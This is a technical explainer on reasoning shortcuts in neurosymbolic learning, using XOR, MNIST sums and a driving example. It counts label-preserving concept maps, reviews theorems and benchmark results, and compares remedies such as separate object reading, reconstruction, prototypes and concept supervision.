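The XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose each image shows two handwritten bits and the label is their XOR. There are four combinations, and each could become any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. To preserve the labels, 00 and 11 must each become 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 must each become 01 or 10:

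| What 00 and 11 become | What 01 and 10 become |
|---|---|
| 00 and 11 | 01 and 10 |
| 11 and 00 | 10 and 01 |
| 00 and 00 | 01 and 01 |
| 11 and 11 | 10 and 10 |

Any of the four entries on the left can be paired with any of the four on the right, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 maps. Only the map that pairs the two top-row entries is correct, so the other 15 are wrong. The data already include every combination, so more images would not reduce the number of wrong maps.

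A different architecture would rule out most of the shortcuts. Suppose one small network reads each bit separately. It can keep the bits, flip them, always answer 0 or always answer 1. A constant answer gives every image the label 0, which is wrong for 01. Flipping turns 01 into 10 and 00 into 11, so every label stays correct. Marconato and colleagues use this case in their overview to show how restricting the extractor reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to one, although the one that remains gets every bit wrong.

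With three bits, whose XOR is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, the formula gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps for an unrestricted network. A single reader shared by all three bits has no shortcut, because flipping all three changes the label. Three independent readers have three shortcuts, because any two of them can flip their bits without changing the label. The number of shortcuts therefore depends on whether the readers share weights as well as on whether each bit is read separately.

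Marconato, Teso and Passerini trained an unrestricted network on the three-bit task, giving it the bits themselves instead of images of them. The network still reached an optimal label loss with wrong concepts, so errors in image recognition cannot explain the result.

Reading concepts separately is easy with digits because each image contains one digit. A dashcam frame can contain both pedestrians and traffic lights, so the designer needs a way to locate each object before applying the same restriction.

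### MNIST-Half: three solutions from four sums

MNIST is a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The MNIST-Half task uses only the digits 0 to 4 and trains on four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Assume that one network reads each digit separately, and write r(2) for the digit it reports when it sees a 2. The labels then require:

- r(0) + r(0) = 0, so r(0) = 0
- r(0) + r(1) = 1, so r(1) = 1
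- r(2) + r(3) = 5, so r(3) = 5 − r(2)
- r(2) + r(4) = 6, so r(4) = 6 − r(2)

No reported digit can exceed 4, so the last equation rules out r(2) = 0 and r(2) = 1. This leaves three solutions:

| Solution | r(0) | r(1) | r(2) | r(3) | r(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 read as 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 read as 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Both wrong solutions fit all four sums but misread every 2, 3 and 4. Adding a fifth sum, 0 + 2 = 2, rules them out, because r(0) = 0 means r(2) must be 2, and the values for 3 and 4 follow.

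The number of wrong solutions depends on details that a designer might overlook. If the network has ten outputs, like an ordinary digit classifier, r(2) can be anything from 0 to 5, and there are five wrong solutions instead of two. The extra sum still removes all of them. Requiring different digits to get different answers also works, since each wrong solution gives two different digits the same answer.

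Reading each digit separately matters even more. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) supplies each pair of digits as one wide image, so an extractor may process the pair as a whole. It can then map each training pair to any pair of digits with the right total. There is one such pair for a total of 0, two for 1, four for 5 and three for 6, which makes 24 possible maps on the training pairs. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 would triple that number, because nothing would connect the new pair to the others. The extra sum resolves the ambiguity only if the network has to read a 2 the same way everywhere.

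### How gradient descent settles on a wrong solution

The gradients explain why training often finds a wrong solution when one exists. In the earlier driving frame, which shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, the network gives p(red) = 0.9 and p(pedestrian) = 0.2, and the label is "stop". The loss of −ln 0.92 has a derivative of −0.8/0.92 = −0.870 with respect to p(red) and −0.1/0.92 = −0.109 with respect to p(pedestrian). A network usually computes each probability p from an unbounded number called a logit, and the derivative with respect to the logit is p(1 − p) times the derivative with respect to p. This gives −0.078 for red and −0.017 for pedestrian. A gradient step therefore raises both logits, but it raises the one for red, which is the wrong concept, 4.5 times as much.

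That ratio is exactly 0.9/0.2. Whenever a label requires at least one of two concepts, their logit gradients are in the same proportion as their current probabilities, whatever the image shows. If only these two logits changed and training continued on this frame until p(red) reached 0.99, p(pedestrian) would rise only to 0.32. The loss would then be about 0.007, leaving very little gradient to correct the error.

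Other frames do not help the network distinguish a pedestrian from a red light. A frame labelled "go" contains neither object, so training on it lowers both probabilities and teaches the network only what an empty road looks like. The preference that decides the outcome can come from the random initial weights.

On MNIST-Half, training can even lower the probability of the correct answer. Suppose the network sees a 2 and a 3, with the label 5, and currently leans towards the wrong reading of both:

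| Reported digit | Image of a 2 | Image of a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Two readings add up to 5. The correct one, 2 + 3, has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the wrong one, 3 + 2, has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Given that the sum is 5, their shares are 26.5% and 73.5%. With a probabilistic inference layer, the gradient on each logit is the digit's current probability minus its share given the label. For the image of a 2, the gradient is 0.5 − 0.735 = −0.235 for "3" and 0.3 − 0.265 = +0.035 for "2". The training step therefore raises the logit of the wrong digit and lowers that of the right one, although both are compatible with the label.

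The sum 0 + 2 = 2 helps prevent this. Once the network recognises zeros, the other image can only be a 2, so the sum acts like a direct label for that digit.

### What the theorems guarantee, and under which assumptions

The count so far covers only deterministic extractors. A network can also divide its probability between two label-preserving maps, for example by giving a pedestrian a 0.6 probability of being a red light and a 0.4 probability of being a pedestrian. With probabilistic logic, any such mixture also has an optimal label loss, so a single wrong map implies infinitely many optimal concept distributions. However, a network that treats concepts as independent cannot express all of them.

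According to an identifiability theorem in the overview by Marconato and colleagues, if no wrong deterministic map exists, every extractor that reaches the maximum likelihood has the correct concepts. The theorem needs the assumptions behind the count and also extremality. Extremality requires that when an extractor mixes two concept combinations with different labels, every label is less probable under the mixture than the top label is under the more decisive combination. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss meet this condition, and Logic Tensor Networks meet it with suitable operators. The theorem describes the best possible solution with unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach that solution.

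A negative result by Yang and colleagues, which the same overview restates, uses *knowledge complexity*, the number of concept combinations that a label rules out, averaged over the labels in the data. With |C| combinations in total, the maximum is |C| − 1, reached when each label leaves exactly one combination possible. For XOR, each label rules out two of the four combinations, so the complexity is 2 and the maximum is 3. Whenever the complexity is below the maximum and the network can represent any function, some extractor has zero label loss and unbounded concept loss.

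An unbounded concept loss is less alarming than it sounds, because the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true concepts and becomes infinite as soon as an extractor is certain of a wrong answer. The theorem also states only that a bad extractor exists. Nearly every practical task has less than the maximum knowledge complexity, including adding two single digits, where a sum of 5 leaves six possible pairs. A low knowledge complexity is therefore a warning about unrestricted networks, but a suitable architecture may still make the task safe.

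When the task is to add two digits, one network reads each digit separately, and all pairs occur in training, the pairs of equal digits determine the concepts. For example, the network can fit 3 + 3 = 6 only by reading a 3 as 3. XOR lacks this property because 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 have the same label, and MNIST-Half lacks it because 0 + 0 is its only pair of equal digits. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved a general version for k inputs, which the overview also covers. If k copies of one concept never have the same label as k copies of another, the concept error is at most of the order of the label error to the power 1/k. For two digits, a label error of 1% then limits the concept error only to some constant times 10%, so a small label error may come with a larger concept error.

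He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, point out that this condition often makes no sense outside arithmetic, because k copies of the same concept may not be a valid input. They assume instead that the network gives all images of one concept the same answer and images of different concepts different answers. Pre-training can encourage this by grouping similar images together. Learning then amounts to assigning a name to each group, and every training example is a constraint on the names. He and Li prove that the task is learnable if these constraints have exactly one solution and unlearnable otherwise. In the learnable case, the concept error is at most ε once the number of examples N satisfies

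N > (1/κ) × ln(|B|/ε)

where |B| is the number of concept sequences that can occur and κ is the lowest probability of any of them. For two digits with all 100 pairs equally likely and ε = 0.05, this gives 100 × ln 2000, or about 760 examples. The number is small because the assumption about groups has already done most of the visual work.

For tasks with several solutions, He and Li bound the average concept error by d/L, where L is the number of concepts and d is the number whose value differs between solutions. If the label is the sum of two digits modulo 9 (the remainder after division by 9), only 0 and 9 are interchangeable, so the bound is 2/10. If the label is the sum modulo 10, a network can misread every digit by 5, because the two errors add up to 10 and leave the label unchanged. All ten digits then differ between solutions, so the bound is 1. Since two rules that look almost the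 same can differ greatly in how fully they determine the concepts, it is safer to compute the solutions than to judge a rule by eye.

Testing only for confusions between two concepts can miss shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, call a set of rules *discriminative* if swapping two concept values never turns one valid map into another. They prove that a task without shortcuts must have this property when the maps are one-to-one, but they also give a counterexample to show that the property is not enough. Three kinds of image should have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require the second value to follow the first and the third to follow the second, with 0 coming after 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but rotating all three, to 1, 2, 0 or to 2, 0, 1, satisfies both rules, so the task has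 two shortcuts.

### Tools that count shortcuts

Counting by hand soon becomes impossible, since the number of maps grows doubly exponentially with the number of concepts. The benchmark suite rsbench, by Bortolotti and colleagues, includes a program called countrss that counts the maps that keep all labels correct. It represents a map as a table of zeros and ones that records which predicted concept corresponds to which true one, and writes the requirement that all labels stay correct as a logical formula. Each solution of the formula is one label-preserving map, so standard software can count the maps by counting solutions. For realistic tasks, countrss uses an approximate counter, whose result is within a chosen margin of the true number with high probability.

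Takemura and colleagues search for a second valid map directly, using answer set programming, a rule language whose solvers can list all solutions. One alternative map is enough to prove that a task is ambiguous. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, and counting them all is #P-complete, so no known method is fast on every task. They applied the search to eight tasks from rsbench and stopped at 10,000 maps:

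| Task | Network outputs | Wrong maps | Wrong one-to-one maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of only even or only odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Systems of equations | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shapes in 3D scenes (CLE4EVR) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| Geometric patterns (Kandinsky) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| Driving, real images (BDD-OIA) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
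| Driving, synthetic images (SDD-OIA) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

The zeros are the most useful results because more training examples can only remove maps. The large numbers are harder to interpret because, for the last four tasks, Takemura and colleagues used between two and eight made-up examples instead of the full training data, and they reduced the Kandinsky task from 18 concepts to 8. A complete dataset would exclude many of these maps. The driving results therefore show that a few examples are far from enough to determine the concepts, but they don't show how many shortcuts remain in the real dataset.

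The count these tools produce also depends on which combinations of true concepts occur in the training data, and the designer has to estimate these if there are no concept annotations. Because the formula would otherwise be far too large, countrss assumes that the network processes concepts separately, so its count can be much too low for an extractor that processes a whole dashcam frame at once.

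The count is also not a probability, because it treats all maps alike and a network may learn some much more easily than others. For example, a network probably needs less training to confuse two similar shapes than to swap unrelated objects arbitrarily. A task with one shortcut may therefore lead to it in half of all training runs, while a task with thousands may rarely lead to any. Only a count of zero has a clear meaning, which is that there is just one correct solution, though training may still fail to reach it.

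### Testing the prediction on MNIST-Half

Takemura and Inoue trained several systems on MNIST-Half, then added sums to see whether the digits became learnable. Case 1 has the four original sums, and Case 2 adds 0 + 2 = 2. Case 3 further adds 0 + 3 = 3, Case 4 adds 0 + 4 = 4 instead, and Case 5 includes all of them. In theory, the digits are ambiguous only in Case 1. The table gives the paper's figures for digit accuracy, in percent, averaged over ten runs. NeurASP combines a neural network with answer set programming, DeepStochLog is related to DeepProbLog and based on probabilistic grammars, and the matrix method is Takemura and Inoue's own.

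| System | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, digit pairs written out | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, rule of addition | 41.0 | 41.1 | 91.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
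| DeepStochLog | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The theory predicts the values near 41% in Case 1. Both wrong solutions recognise 0 and 1 and misread the other three digits, and zeros and ones make up about 41% of the MNIST test images of these five digits. He and Li's theorem assumes that networks give different digits different answers by themselves. These networks evidently did not, since doing so would have excluded both wrong solutions.

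The 19.1% values have a different cause. A network that answers "0" for every image would get this score and also get most of the sums wrong. That is a failure to fit the labels, so it does not count as a reasoning shortcut.

The last two rows are probably fractions printed as percentages. An accuracy of 0.2% would be far below random guessing, whereas 20% is about what guessing among five digits achieves. If the DeepStochLog values are also fractions, they mean 40% in the first two cases and 100% in the last two, where the system learned the digits perfectly. Takemura and Inoue read the numbers as percentages and conclude that both systems remained at low accuracy, but the rows are not reliable evidence for that.

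In Takemura and Inoue's printed encoding, the rule for the label 5 accepts only "2 and 3" and rejects "3 and 2" and "4 and 1", which also add up to 5. This determines both digits, so even Case 1 would have a single solution. The version of NeurASP with written-out pairs uses rules of the same form, which may be why it reached 97.4% in Case 2 while the version with the ordinary rule of addition stayed at 41.1%. Takemura and Inoue attribute the success of NeurASP and their own method to the direct link between network outputs and logical statements, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this link from that of the extra information in the rules. The matrix method's 41.1% in Case 1 is hard to reconcile with the printed encoding, so either the program used more permissive rules or training failed to find the only solution.

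The version of NeurASP with the rule of addition avoids this doubt, and its Case 2 result is the most informative in the table. The five sums have only one solution, yet the network scored 41%, the same as when there were three solutions. It reached 91.5% only after Takemura and Inoue added 0 + 3 = 3, a sum that follows logically from the other five.

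## Giving the concepts their intended meaning

A remedy for reasoning shortcuts therefore has to both remove the wrong solutions and help training reach the correct one, because training can fail to reach it even when no other solution exists. The available remedies range from changing the network's structure, which needs no annotation, to labelling every concept in every frame.

### Reading each object separately

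An extractor that receives one cropped object at a time must label it without using the rest of the image. Researchers call this restriction architectural disentanglement.

In their 2023 study of remedies, Marconato and colleagues tested separate reading on three-bit XOR and on the addition of two digits, with every combination in the training data. For each method, they trained networks until 30 of them had a near-optimal label likelihood. None of the networks with separate reading learned a shortcut. Without it, every XOR network did, as did 82.9% to 100% of the addition networks, depending on the method.

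A shared reader leaves no wrong solution in these tasks, but it does in driving. Suppose a detector cuts out each object, and one network labels it as a pedestrian, a red light or a green light. The network must label a green light "green light", since any other label would stop the car. But it can label a pedestrian either "pedestrian" or "red light", and likewise a red light. This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 solutions instead of 27. Of the three wrong ones, one swaps the two labels and the other two give both objects the same label. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that hand-drawn bounding boxes, which could supply the cut-outs, are seldom available and that automatic detectors add noise.

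Separate reading also leaves wrong solutions when the data are incomplete. The usual test is MNIST-EvenOdd, which trains on the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 for even digits, and 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9 for odd ones. If the network reads a 0 as some digit a, the even sums force it to read a 6 as 6 − a, a 4 as 4 + a, an 8 as 8 − a and a 2 as 2 + a. Every a from 0 to 5 works, so the even digits have six solutions. The odd digits also have six, which makes 36 in total, 35 of them wrong. One of the 35 uses only three names:

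| Digit in the image | Network's reading |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 5 or 6 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 7 or 8 | 5 |
| 4 or 9 | 7 |

All eight sums come out right (4 + 8 becomes 7 + 5, for example), yet the network misreads all ten digits.

### Adding rules or tasks

The designer can also make the rules stricter. For the driving example, the overview suggests adding a rule that red and green lights exclude each other. Suppose the network labels cut-outs from the frames, and some frames show a pedestrian next to a green light. Labelling the pedestrian "red light" would then break the new rule, which eliminates two of the three wrong solutions. The remaining solution labels red lights "pedestrian", which the new rule permits. A network that reads whole frames can also avoid breaking the rule by not reporting the green light whenever a pedestrian is present.

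Takemura and colleagues automate the search for extra constraints. Their algorithm finds a wrong map, adds a constraint that excludes it, and repeats until only the intended map is left. It needs at most as many rounds as there are wrong maps, but finding the smallest set of constraints to add is NP-hard. Some rules also can't be constrained further. For example, making the rule of addition stricter would change what addition means.

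In such cases a second task can help. Training one extractor on two tasks leaves only the solutions that satisfy the rules of both. In MNIST-Half, for instance, the training data could include products as well as sums. The images of 2 and 3 have sum 5 and product 6, so the network must read the 2 as either 2 or 3. The images of 2 and 4 have sum 6 and product 8, so it must also read the 2 as either 2 or 4, which leaves 2 as the only reading that fits both pairs.

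The 2023 study tried combining sums and products on three pairs of digits, using DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. After training on sums alone, all three methods had a concept F1 score of about 0 out of 100. Training on products alone gave scores of 37.6, 76.1 and 78.1, respectively, and training on both gave 99.8, 99.8 and 98.3.

The choice of examples matters as much as the choice of tasks. The overview describes sum and product as sufficient for a task with the training pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2). With only those pairs, the network could still swap 3 and 2, because neither operation depends on order. A third label for which digit is larger would rule out this swap. With only the sum and that label, the network could still read 3 and 2 as 4 and 1.

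In driving, records of ambulances in emergencies could serve as the second task. An ambulance in an emergency stops only for pedestrians, so its action provides a label for "pedestrian" without manual annotation. Collecting such records for enough situations is difficult.

### Penalties that need no labels

Other remedies add a loss term that penalises suspicious-looking concepts. In *reconstruction*, a second network, the decoder, must redraw the input from the concepts and some variables for style, such as handwriting. If the extractor labels 0, 1, 5 and 6 all as "3", the decoder lacks the information to draw the right digit. Perfect reconstruction therefore requires the extractor to give different outputs for different combinations of true concepts.

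In the short paper that gave the formula for label-preserving maps, Marconato and colleagues also show that perfect reconstruction reduces each factor (n_y)^(n_y) to n_y!. For three-bit XOR with an unrestricted network, the number of maps falls from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. For pedestrian and red light, it falls from 27 to 3! = 6, including the swap. On MNIST-EvenOdd, one wrong solution remains out of 35, and it maps every even digit to an odd one and every odd digit to an even one.

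The result assumes that the style variables carry no information about the concepts. Otherwise the decoder could get the identity of the digit from them and ignore the concepts. Reconstructing a street scene is also much harder than reconstructing a digit, and the overview describes reconstruction as impractical for BDD-OIA.

*Contrastive learning* discourages the same mergers without a decoder. It alters an image slightly, trains the network to give both versions the same concepts, and trains it to give different images different concepts. No theorem guarantees that this reduces the number of shortcuts. The alterations must also preserve the image's meaning, so a 6 can't be turned upside down, because it would become a 9. The method can separate pedestrians from red lights, but it doesn't determine which group gets the label "pedestrian".

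*Entropy maximisation* averages the predicted concepts over a batch of examples and rewards an even spread. A network that predicts only 3, 5 or 7 has an entropy of at most ln 3 = 1.10, while using all ten digits equally gives ln 10 = 2.30. The method takes almost no computation, but an even spread is the wrong target for rare concepts. The entropy of a yes-or-no concept is highest at 50%, but annotators marked each of the 21 concepts as present in 0.6% to 34% of the BDD-OIA training frames.

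*Smoothing* keeps the network from becoming certain of any concept, even when it is right. This prevents confident wrong answers, but the network can still split its probability equally between a right and a wrong explanation of the same label.

The 2023 study compared several of these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, using networks that read each digit separately. The table gives concept F1 scores out of 100, averaged over ten runs. "Two labelled digits" means the networks received the correct concept for every 4 and every 9 in the training data.

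| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Two labelled digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and two labelled digits | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The two labelled digits should have been enough to fix the rest, because reading a 4 as 4 means that a = 0, which fixes the other even digits, and the 9 does the same for the odd ones. Yet two of the methods scored near zero. Recognising only the 4 and the 9 would have given an average of about 20 over the ten digits, so these networks evidently failed to learn even the labelled digits. The semantic loss scored 21.5, about what those two digits alone would give. Marconato and colleagues attribute its weaker results to its separate layer for the label, which can predict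 the sum without correct concepts.

The labels already exclude every wrong solution, so the entropy term cannot have helped by excluding more. It probably helped by penalising the use of only a few names during training. NeurASP likewise showed on MNIST-Half that a unique solution does not guarantee successful training.

On BDD-OIA, the entropy term alone raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 48.1 without lowering its action score. This is a useful gain because the term needs no annotation, but the score is still well below the 60.5 that concept supervision achieved.

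### Prototypes from a few labelled examples

Penalties without labels can at best sort the objects into the right groups, and someone still has to name those groups. An engineer can do this after training by comparing the network's outputs with a few annotated images and renaming the outputs to match. This works only if training has kept the concepts apart, because renaming cannot separate concepts that the network has merged.

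Andolfi and Giunchiglia supply the names during training instead. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and averages the embeddings of the labelled examples of each concept to obtain a *prototype*. The probability of concept c for an image x depends on its distance from the prototypes:

p(c | x) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ exp(−d_k²), summed over all concepts k in the same group

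where d_c is the distance between the embedding and the prototype of c. For example, if an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "2" and 3 from that for "3", and no other digit is near, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Training alternates between classifying the labelled examples and fitting the labels and rules on the rest of the data.

The prototypes change how the rules correct the network. In one of the paper's examples, a photo of a dog lies closest to the prototype for "dog", and the rules relate animals to classes such as mammal and bird. With the semantic loss, the correction is about 2.0 for dog, 0.3 for cat, 0.25 for duck and 0.0005 for shark. In an ordinary network, all four would be about 1.0. Training still strengthens the network's initial bias towards one interpretation, as in the driving example, but that bias now comes from labelled examples instead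 of random weights.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled example per concept can exclude as many wrong solutions as labelling every occurrence. The proof assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. This assumption is plausible for digits but much less so for a concept like "obstacle on the left".

They tested the method on MNIST-EvenOdd and Kand-Logic. For MNIST-EvenOdd they used 6,720 training pairs and one labelled image of each digit. In Kand-Logic, the network looks for patterns in the shapes and colours of simple figures. Here they used nine labelled figures, and a trained detector cut the figures out of the images. Their comparison networks first trained on the same labelled images and more than 150 altered copies. The table gives concept accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

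| Task | System | No concept labels | Pre-training on the labelled images | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 8 | 64 | 97 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic loss | 8 | 52 | 98 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 13 | 51 | 95 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | CCN+ | 3 | 33 | 96 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 39 | 92 | 94 |
| Kand-Logic | Semantic loss | 35 | 91 | 92 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Networks | 36 | 90 | 91 |

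On Kand-Logic, ordinary pre-training recovered the concepts almost as well as prototypes did, so the recovery there is due mainly to the labelled figures. Prototypes did improve the final answers, raising DeepProbLog's label accuracy from 81% to 99%. On MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes have a large advantage in concept accuracy, but it shrinks for some systems when the comparison network is trained on the labelled images again before every pass through the data. That variant reached 95% with the semantic loss and 84% with DeepProbLog, but only 27% with Logic Tensor Networks. Part of the benefit therefore comes from using the labels throughout training and not only at the start.

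Models learn concepts less accurately when some concepts have no labelled examples. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

### Full concept supervision, and which concept to label first

Full concept supervision adds a loss term for every wrong concept in every annotated example. If the annotations cover all combinations, only the correct map remains. Covering them all is difficult because 21 yes-or-no concepts have 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million. If the annotations cover only some combinations, the network can still assign wrong concepts to the rest. With pedestrian and red light, annotating one of the three combinations that mean "stop" leaves 9 of the 27 maps, and annotating two leaves 3. Also requiring perfect reconstruction would reduce these numbers to 2 and 1.

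Most projects can afford less labelling, so it matters which concept they label. Suppose the driving network reads whole frames, all eight combinations of pedestrian, red light and green light occur, and the budget covers labelling one concept in every frame. The engineers also plan to reuse the extractor in the ambulance.

| Concept labelled | Label-preserving maps left | Possible errors in an emergency |
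|---|---|---|
| None | 186,624 | drives at pedestrians, waits at red lights |
| Green light | 729 | drives at pedestrians, waits at red lights |
| Red light | 4,096 | drives at pedestrians if the light is also red, waits at red lights |
| Pedestrian | 4,096 | none |

Labelling green lights excludes the most maps but does not make the ambulance safer, because it rules out many harmless confusions and leaves the dangerous one. Labelling red lights excludes as many maps as labelling pedestrians, but only the pedestrian labels make the ambulance safe. The best concept to label is the one whose confusion would do the most harm, and counting shortcuts does not identify it. The overview similarly recommends supervising high-stakes concepts directly.

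The pedestrian labels also partly determine the meaning of "red light". If a frame is labelled "stop" and has no pedestrian, the light must be red. When a pedestrian is present, the red-light output remains arbitrary, so the system's explanation for stopping could still include a red light that is not there. The green-light output remains arbitrary in every frame.

Once the engineers have chosen a concept to label, they can save money by choosing which frames to label. The overview describes asking annotators about the concepts on which several trained extractors disagree. This needed fewer labels than relying on a single network's uncertainty.

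Labels give a concept its intended meaning only if the annotators share that meaning. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two BDD-OIA frames in which pedestrians are crossing the street. The annotation marks them in only one, because in the other the car stopped for a red light. So "pedestrian" in this dataset means a pedestrian who caused the car to stop. An extractor that learned these labels perfectly would report no pedestrian at a red light, and the ambulance would drive on even when someone was crossing. For the budget above to improve safety, annotators would need instructions to mark every pedestrian, whatever made the car stop.

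Using foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) to produce the annotations would reduce the cost. According to the overview, these models can get even basic visual concepts wrong, so a person would still need to check a sample.

### Letting people inspect and correct concepts

People can also look for errors after training and correct them through the rules. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* demonstrates this with Logic Tensor Networks and GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained without any rules. For each concept, the user collects example images and counterexamples. A simple classifier called a *linear probe* then learns to distinguish the two sets from the activity inside GoogLeNet. The user can then use the probe's output as a truth value in a logical formula.

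The demonstration used probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and members of the horse family, each built from 150 images of the concept and 150 counterexamples. The formula "every striped member of the horse family is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 images. Images without a striped member of the horse family satisfy the formula vacuously, so the figure depends on which images the user includes and is a less clear account of the network's behaviour than it looks.

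The user then found that the quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, also counted as a zebra. To exclude it, the user added a probe for black-and-white objects and a rule that a striped member of the horse family is not a zebra unless it is black and white. The rule's truth rose from 0.09 before retraining to 0.94 after five iterations, when the truth of "zebra" for the quagga image was 0.08. The network still recognised the image as a striped member of the horse family, with a truth of 0.97.

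The user quickly corrected how the stripes and the type of animal determine the class, but this did not repair a reasoning shortcut, because the network had recognised both concepts correctly from the start. According to the paper, the approach should also reduce reasoning shortcuts, but the quagga example does not test this. A closer test would be to build a probe from pictures of pedestrians and check whether "pedestrian" implies the driving system's "red light" output on frames without a red light. A high truth value would show that the system had merged the two concepts. The method would then need labelled images of pedestrians, so it does not remove the need for concept labels.

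### Whether annotation defeats the purpose of the rules

A network could learn the concepts from annotations alone, but the rules can reduce the number of labels it needs, provided it has a few reliable examples to start from. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the rule of addition in principle lets one labelled even digit determine all five even digits, and one labelled odd digit determine the other five. In practice, ten labelled images were enough for 95% to 98% accuracy when the network also had 6,720 pairs labelled only with their sums. Andolfi and Giunchiglia varied the number of those pairs and found that the prototype networks converged to stable solutions as the number grew, while ordinary extractors with the same concept labels remained unstable.

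This evidence comes from digits and simple geometric figures, where one example looks much like the next. The result on real driving images is far weaker. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 BDD-OIA frames with all 21 concepts, out of about 16,000 training frames, and combined prototypes with DeepProbLog:

| Measure | No concept labels | Pre-training | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept F1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
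| Action accuracy | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The concept score doubled but remained very low, and its standard deviation of 0.15 is almost as large as the score itself. The actions became less accurate. The 2023 study reported a concept score of 39.4 out of 100 for DeepProbLog on the same dataset without concept labels. The two papers must therefore differ in their networks or in how they average F1, so their scores are not comparable. Within the newer experiment, however, the gain is much smaller than on the digits.

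Several things probably contributed. Some concepts are rare, so 126 frames contain few examples of them. The annotations depend on why the car stopped, and the network received one embedding for the whole frame rather than a cut-out of each object. More labels would help with the first problem, but not necessarily with the other two. According to the overview, full concept supervision has prevented all shortcuts on the digit and shape benchmarks, but not on BDD-OIA. An engineer can therefore expect a few labels to suffice when objects are easy to isolate and look alike within each concept, but has no comparable evidence for street scenes.

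## Weighing the data against the rules during training

Many of the remedies above add a term to the loss, as the semantic loss does, and each term needs a weight. If some training labels contradict a rule, the weight determines how far the network departs from that rule, even if the network satisfied it at the start.

### How labels pull a network off a rule it obeys

Suppose a network describes a traffic light by choosing one of four cases: red only, green only, neither or both. The rule forbids "both". Let p be the probability that the network gives to "both", and suppose that a share q of the images carry that label, perhaps through annotation errors. The data loss is the usual logarithmic loss on the label, averaged over the images, which is known as *cross-entropy*. Adding the semantic loss with weight μ, the parts of the total that depend on p are

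−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) − μ ln(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q + μ)/(1 − p). Setting it to zero gives q(1 − p) = p(1 − q + μ), which simplifies to

p = q/(1 + μ)

If one label in ten breaks the rule, the best p is 0.10 with no penalty, 0.05 with μ = 1 and 0.01 with μ = 9, and it stays above zero for any finite μ.

Suppose the network initially satisfies the rule almost perfectly, with p = 0.001. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of "both" is p(1 + μ) − q. With μ = 1 this is 0.002 − 0.1 = −0.098, so gradient descent raises the logit, and p climbs towards 0.05. The labels contribute p − q = −0.099 to this gradient and the penalty only μp = 0.001. The penalty's gradient is therefore weakest when the network satisfies the rule, which is also when the opposing gradient from the labels is strongest. Keeping p at 0.001 would require μ = q/p − 1 =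 99.

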